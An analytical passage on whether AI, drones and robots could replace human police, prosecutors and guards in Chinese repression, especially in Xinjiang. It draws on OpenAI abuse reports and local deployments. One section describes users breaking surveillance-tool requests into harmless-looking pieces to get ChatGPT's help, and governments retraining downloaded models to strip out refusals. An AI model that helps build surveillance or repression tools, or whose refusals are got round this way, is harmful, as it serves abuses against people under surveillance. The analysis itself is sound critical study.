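OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) provides the clearest sign that officials want to use AI against Uyghurs. The company banned a user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, who had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The system would compare transport bookings with police records and warn the authorities when people it classed as high-risk were travelling. The user did not ask for help building the system, and OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had built it.

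This system would need very little new AI, since comparing a list of passengers with a list of suspects is the sort of task the IJOP already did in 2017. It would also create work at the destination, where somebody would have to meet the train or visit the hotel. The proposal didn't define "high-risk", and with a broad definition, the police in a large city might get more warnings than they could follow up.

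OpenAI warns that its cases give only a limited picture, because they seem to involve individuals rather than institutions adopting its models. One banned user wanted promotional material and plans for a tool to scan social media for political, ethnic and religious content, supposedly for a government client. In a later case, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports online activity aimed at people in China and critics abroad that matched some of the tactics a user had described. That is better evidence of real operations than a proposal, but it doesn't show how much of the work AI did. Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at OpenAI, told CNN in a story carried by KRDO that Chinese officials had heard of AI and were thinking "maybe we can use this to get a little bit better", which seems a fair description of what the cases show.

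### Investigating suspects and deciding their fate

In investigations, language models mostly help with desk work. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) reports that Chinese police were trying out DeepSeek to combine case records, write incident reports and advise officers at the scene. Most of these uses were pilots, and the police mainly used the model to draft documents. The paper's source for the claim about drafting is Pei's book, which came out before police forces rushed to adopt DeepSeek in 2025, so it is weak evidence of how they use the model. The claim is still plausible, because drafting reports is one of the easiest tasks to give a language model.

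The possible saving in Xinjiang looks small. At three hours per person, the IJOP's list for one week in June 2017 would have kept about 1,220 officers busy. If one of those hours was paperwork and the other two went on travelling, knocking on doors and asking questions, a language model that did all the paperwork would have cut the number needed to about 810. The 410 officers saved are less than half of one per cent of the estimated police force.

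An AI model could question people by phone or video, which would also save officers the travel. It would learn less than an officer who can look around the room, and nobody would be there to detain the person. But a phone call might be enough for routine checks, such as whether a man has borrowed his brother's car.

Prosecutors have more paperwork, so they have more to gain from AI. In April 2025 Anhui, a province in eastern China, introduced an AI system for theft, assault and traffic cases that reportedly cut the time prosecutors spent reviewing a case by 50 to 70 per cent. The province could employ fewer prosecutors, or it could keep them all and have them review two to three times as many cases, which would send more work to the courts and prisons.

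China's Supreme People's Court said in 2022 that AI would never make rulings, but in Shenzhen an AI system for civil and commercial cases drafts judgments for the judge to confirm. A busy judge might confirm nearly all of them, so the software would in effect decide the cases even though the judge kept the job. Xinjiang's officials had already shown with the June list that making decisions takes little labour if nobody cares whether they are correct.

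### Checking up on officials

AI could do most to weaken the loyalty constraint, without replacing any enforcers, by supervising them. Shanghai's prosecutors use a system that compares their decisions with its own recommendations. If a prosecutor wants to drop a case when the system recommends prosecution, or prefers probation when it recommends prison, the prosecutor has to explain why and submit an approval form to a superior.

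Both of these examples concern leniency. The system may also flag prosecutors who are too harsh, but the pressure in China is to be harsh, since its courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024. The past cases a model learns from will contain very few in which the accused went free. A prosecutor who doubts a case would have to defend that doubt in writing, and could avoid having to explain anything by going along with the system.

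Such a system would have made it much harder for Wang Yongzhi to release more than 7,000 detainees quietly. Each release would have left a record that he had gone against the recommendation, and the party might have noticed within days instead of months. He would have had to get his superiors' approval, falsify the reasons or persuade someone to switch the system off.

AI could also catch the shirking that the IJOP app missed. A current language model could probably read every report in a county and flag an official who always gives the same explanation for missing villagers, or photographs supposedly taken on different days that show the same shadows. A human inspector could do this, but not for millions of reports. The systems in Shanghai and Shenzhen check prosecutors and judges, however, and it isn't known whether any police force in Xinjiang uses AI to check its own officers.

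Somebody loyal would still have to act on the results. A county leader might ignore a list of lazy officials because he agrees with them. Sending a copy straight to Beijing would solve that problem, as long as Beijing has enough people, or enough trust in its software, to act on reports from every county.

### Drones and their pilots

Police drones are already common in China, but many still need human pilots. In Jiujiang, a city in the south-east, one police unit reported in 2024 that it had more than 560 drones covering 4,200 square kilometres. In Shaoxing, near Hangzhou, officer Fu Zhuoren used a joystick to steer a drone while monitoring holiday crowds in October 2026. Tide News' *警察叔叔会“飞”！* (2026) reports that Fu began as a low-ranking auxiliary and became a regular officer in 2025. The new technology seems to have helped him get a better job.

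In a September 2025 contract, Shanghai's police agreed to pay a company up to 3.26 million RMB for drone pilots to work eight hours a day, five days a week, for about seven months. If each pilot cost 15,000 RMB a month, that would pay for about 30 of them. In June 2026, the police signed a larger contract, worth up to 13.2 million RMB for a year. It covers "flight services" rather than pilots, so the contractor may provide automated drones, people or both.

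Automation could remove most of these jobs. In the mountains along the Yangtze river, drones now take off from docking stations and look for signs of landslides by themselves, and one technician can manage several stations remotely. Xinhua's *Drone docking stations improve geological monitoring in Three Gorges region* (2026) reports that pilots no longer need to live nearby. A police force could presumably patrol a quiet city in the same way, although people can hide indoors when they hear a drone.

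Harbin, in north-east China, uses an automated drone network for city inspections. According to ChinaTechNews' *Harbin Builds Automated Drone Governance Network* (2026), the network has 11 docking stations. In about its first five months, it made more than 2,800 flights and found over 300 fire hazards, environmental violations and other problems. Local officials say it is 60 per cent more efficient than ground patrols, but the report doesn't explain how they measured this. The drones flew for 400 hours in total, or about a quarter of an hour a day for each station. When the AI finds a problem, it sends a work order to a human.

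In the centre of Harbin's new district, the drones can reach an emergency in seven minutes. Chen Quanguo expected his police to arrive in under one minute, and they could also detain people. To replace the convenience police stations, drones would need to be much closer together, and the government would have to accept that they can follow a suspect but not detain him. They could already replace many auxiliaries on routine patrols, where the purpose is to watch and be seen.

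### Robots on the street

The best-documented police robots in China direct traffic. Hangzhou put 15 of them to work on 1 May 2026. They move on wheels, copy traffic officers' hand signals and tell riders to put on a helmet or get back behind the line. If someone ignores three reminders, the robot sends a record to a police centre (People's Daily, *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad*, 2026), where a human decides what to do (Popa, *China’s robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*, 2026).

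The robots could save some labour. Their maker, SUPCON, says in AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026) that they work from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. without remote control. If all 15 did that every day and each fully replaced an officer, they would cover the hours of 23 people working 50-hour weeks. The true number is probably lower. Popa reports that the robots run for eight or nine hours a day, and the officer People's Daily interviewed was directing traffic on the other side of the same junction. He said the robot left officers more time for accidents and emergencies, which suggests that the police kept the officers and gave them other work.

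SUPCON also says the robots have given more than 170,000 warnings and cut some violations by over 40 per cent. Reuters, which wrote the AsiaOne article, could not verify these figures. If the figures are right, a machine can change people's behaviour without the power to punish them. But the riders presumably know that human police can fine them, and people might soon learn to ignore the robot on a street with no police.

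These machines are still very rare. SUPCON counted nearly 50 in about eight cities in August 2026 and expected almost 200 by the end of the year, which would be one for every 565 officers in Xinjiang's estimated 2017 police force. Other cities have bought or tested similar machines. People's Daily's *Smart traffic police robot directs traffic in Jingzhou, C China's Hubei* (2026) describes one that joined officers at a junction in October. Hangzhou's police also have a patrol unit of robot dogs, drones and driverless vehicles, but *Hangzhou deploys first AI-powered patrol unit at West Lake* (2026) mostly describes a demonstration in which the machines watched a crowd and gave directions by loudspeaker.

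Companies want to sell machines that do more. Wang and Liang (2026), in *Public security tech expo in Lianyungang showcases hummingbird flying vehicles*, report that a police trade fair in September displayed humanoid robots, robot dogs and "smart capture devices". A trade fair display is very weak evidence that police can use a machine on a suspect. Popa adds that Chinese law gives the power to use force to officers, not equipment. If a machine could do the job, the law probably wouldn't stop the government for long, since the government can change it, and in Xinjiang it detained huge numbers of people without going through the courts.

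### Why robot tests say little about arrests

Robots are improving quickly. Language models can now control simulated humanoids in tests, though not reliably, and carmakers have tried humanoid robots on their production lines.

Neither kind of trial tests police work. A simulated robot can't hurt anyone or break down in the rain. A robot on a production line handles parts that don't resist, in a place arranged to suit the work. A person resisting arrest may run, hide or grab the robot's arm, and friends may come to help. Unless its owner didn't care whether he died, the robot would have to hold on to him without killing him.

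A home search would be hard even if the family stayed calm. The robot would have to look under carpets and empty cupboards, which means handling soft, heavy and fragile things in rooms it had never seen before. Suppose a search has 20 steps and a robot manages each with 96 per cent success. If one failure ruins the search and failures are independent, it will complete only 44 per cent of them. With 99.9 per cent success at each step, it would complete 98 per cent. (A robot that can notice its mistakes and try again would do better in both cases.)

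A prison guard's most important work may come once a year, when a prisoner attacks a cellmate or tries to escape. A test of 100 short attempts can't measure how a machine handles such rare events, and prisoners have years to find its weaknesses.

Chinese prisons have automated some of their surveillance of inmates. State media reported more than 100 "smart prisons" in August 2023. One prison in Guangzhou has a face-recognition roll call that also flags inmates who look angry, so that a psychologist can intervene. The roll call saves guards from counting inmates, but the anger alerts create work for the psychologist. At the rate used earlier of two hours of staff time per prisoner each week, the estimated 459,234 people serving long sentences in Xinjiang would need about 18,000 staff. If machines could take over half of a guard's work, the prisons would still need about 9,000 staff to do tasks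 such as locking and unlocking cells.

Shooting into a crowd takes less skill than arresting one person in it, and an armed drone doesn't have to open doors or carry anyone to a van. Machines may therefore be able to replace soldiers in a massacre before they can replace auxiliaries in their daily work. This would matter a great deal in a crisis like East Germany's in 1989, when a ruler most fears that his forces will refuse orders. But mass killing would not have given Xinjiang's government what it wanted, which included workers for its factories and a region that looked normal to tourists.

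### The people a ruler would still need

Even if robots did all the arresting and guarding, people would have to build, run and repair them. Many of these people already work for companies rather than the police. Baidu, the search engine company, built the platform in Zhangjiang, and the technology firm iFlyTek developed software that police, prosecutors and courts share in Shanghai. A refusal would have very different effects depending on who refused:

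| People | What they could do | How a ruler could protect himself |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Stop fixing faults, or hide instructions in the software | Have rival teams, or AI, check their work |
| Data-centre staff | Shut down the system within minutes | Keep copies in several regions |
| Repair crews | Let cameras, drones and robots slowly fail | Hire others, since many people can learn the job |
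| Commanders | Ignore the ruler's orders, or use the machines against him | Require two people to approve major orders, and record every command |

A smaller group of enforcers is easier to reward. At the average auxiliary's wage of 4,700 RMB a month, Xinjiang's estimated 113,000 police would cost about 6.4 billion RMB a year. A ruler who replaced them with machines and 1,000 specialists could pay each specialist 6.4 million RMB a year from the same budget, if the machines were free. He could also investigate every specialist's family and friends, which would be a huge job if he had to do it for 113,000 police.

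But each specialist could do more damage by refusing. Suppose each person who works for the ruler has a one per cent chance of refusing in a crisis. In a force of 100,000, about 1,000 people refuse and the rest carry on. If the system instead needs all 12 of its engineers to run, there is an 11 per cent chance that a refusal will stop it. Training a substitute for each engineer reduces this to about 0.1 per cent.

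These figures assume that people decide independently, which they don't. Police who see others refuse may join them, so a large force can collapse very quickly. A dozen engineers in one building could also agree to stop work. A careful ruler would probably prefer the small group, because he can pay, watch and duplicate it. Without those precautions, the only person who understands the system might leave the country.

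### Whether the AI itself would refuse

Human enforcers sometimes refuse orders, and companies can train AI models to do the same. Under Anthropic's constitution, for example, Claude models should refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately. A ruler whose police relied on such a model might lose its help when he most needed it.

So far, bans by AI companies have been a more visible obstacle to using AI for surveillance than refusals by their models. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes users, probably in China, who got ChatGPT to help write sales pitches for a social media monitoring tool and to edit and debug its code. Each request probably looked harmless, since a few lines of faulty code may not reveal what the program is for. OpenAI banned the users, but the tool ran on other companies' models, so the ban could not shut it down.

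Downloadable models remove most of this obstacle. A government can run one on its own computers, where the developer can't see the requests or ban the user. If the model refuses, engineers can retrain it on examples of the behaviour they want, which usually removes most refusals. Chinese companies publish many such models, and according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, state support has played a substantial part in their success. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) don't recommend particular models for government work or say how officials should choose them.

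China also requires AI models to support "core socialist values", and a national standard requires companies to test them with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. The resulting refusals protect the party rather than the people under surveillance, but they could still make the models less useful to the police. A model that won't discuss a banned subject may be bad at interpreting posts about it, and one whose training data left out forbidden material may not recognise a new protest slogan. The police would need a separate version trained on the forbidden material and able to discuss it. This would inconvenience the government but hardly limit its power for long.

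### Errors and false reports

Ryan and colleagues note that early versions of the IJOP wrongly classed some people as high-risk, but the police had orders to follow it without question. SUPCON says its traffic robots recognise violations with more than 95 per cent accuracy. If this means that one warning in 20 could be wrong, as many as 8,500 of the 170,000 warnings may be mistakes. A mistaken reminder about a helmet does little harm, but the same error rate in arrests would be disastrous for the people wrongly arrested.

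An AI system's errors might not bother the government much, since in 2017 it seems to have preferred locking up too many people to missing a suspect. Errors limit a ruler only when they hurt him, for example if the system misses a real plot or accuses his own supporters. Military researchers in China do worry about errors. Cheung and Lau report that these researchers found that a smaller DeepSeek model sometimes gave unstable tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. An army has more reason to care than a camp commander, because its mistakes may kill its own soldiers.

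Language models could make errors harder to notice. When the IJOP flagged a man because his car belonged to his brother, an officer could see how weak the reason was. A language model might combine the same fact with a deleted message and a trip to Urumqi in a fluent report that sounds much more convincing. An officer afraid of seeming lenient has little reason to question it.

The system also depends on what officials report. Minders in Xinjiang staged photographs, and according to Zhang, county leaders hid the true number of detainees. AI can catch crude deception by comparing reports with location records or camera footage. But officials will learn what it checks, and they can also use AI to write home-visit reports that differ just enough to look real.

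False entries in old records can also cause a model to make mistakes. The official who rushed through his checks repeatedly recorded that missing villagers had been working in the fields. A model trained on those forms may classify nearly all villagers who drop out of the records as farming, and would then fail to flag one who had left the country.
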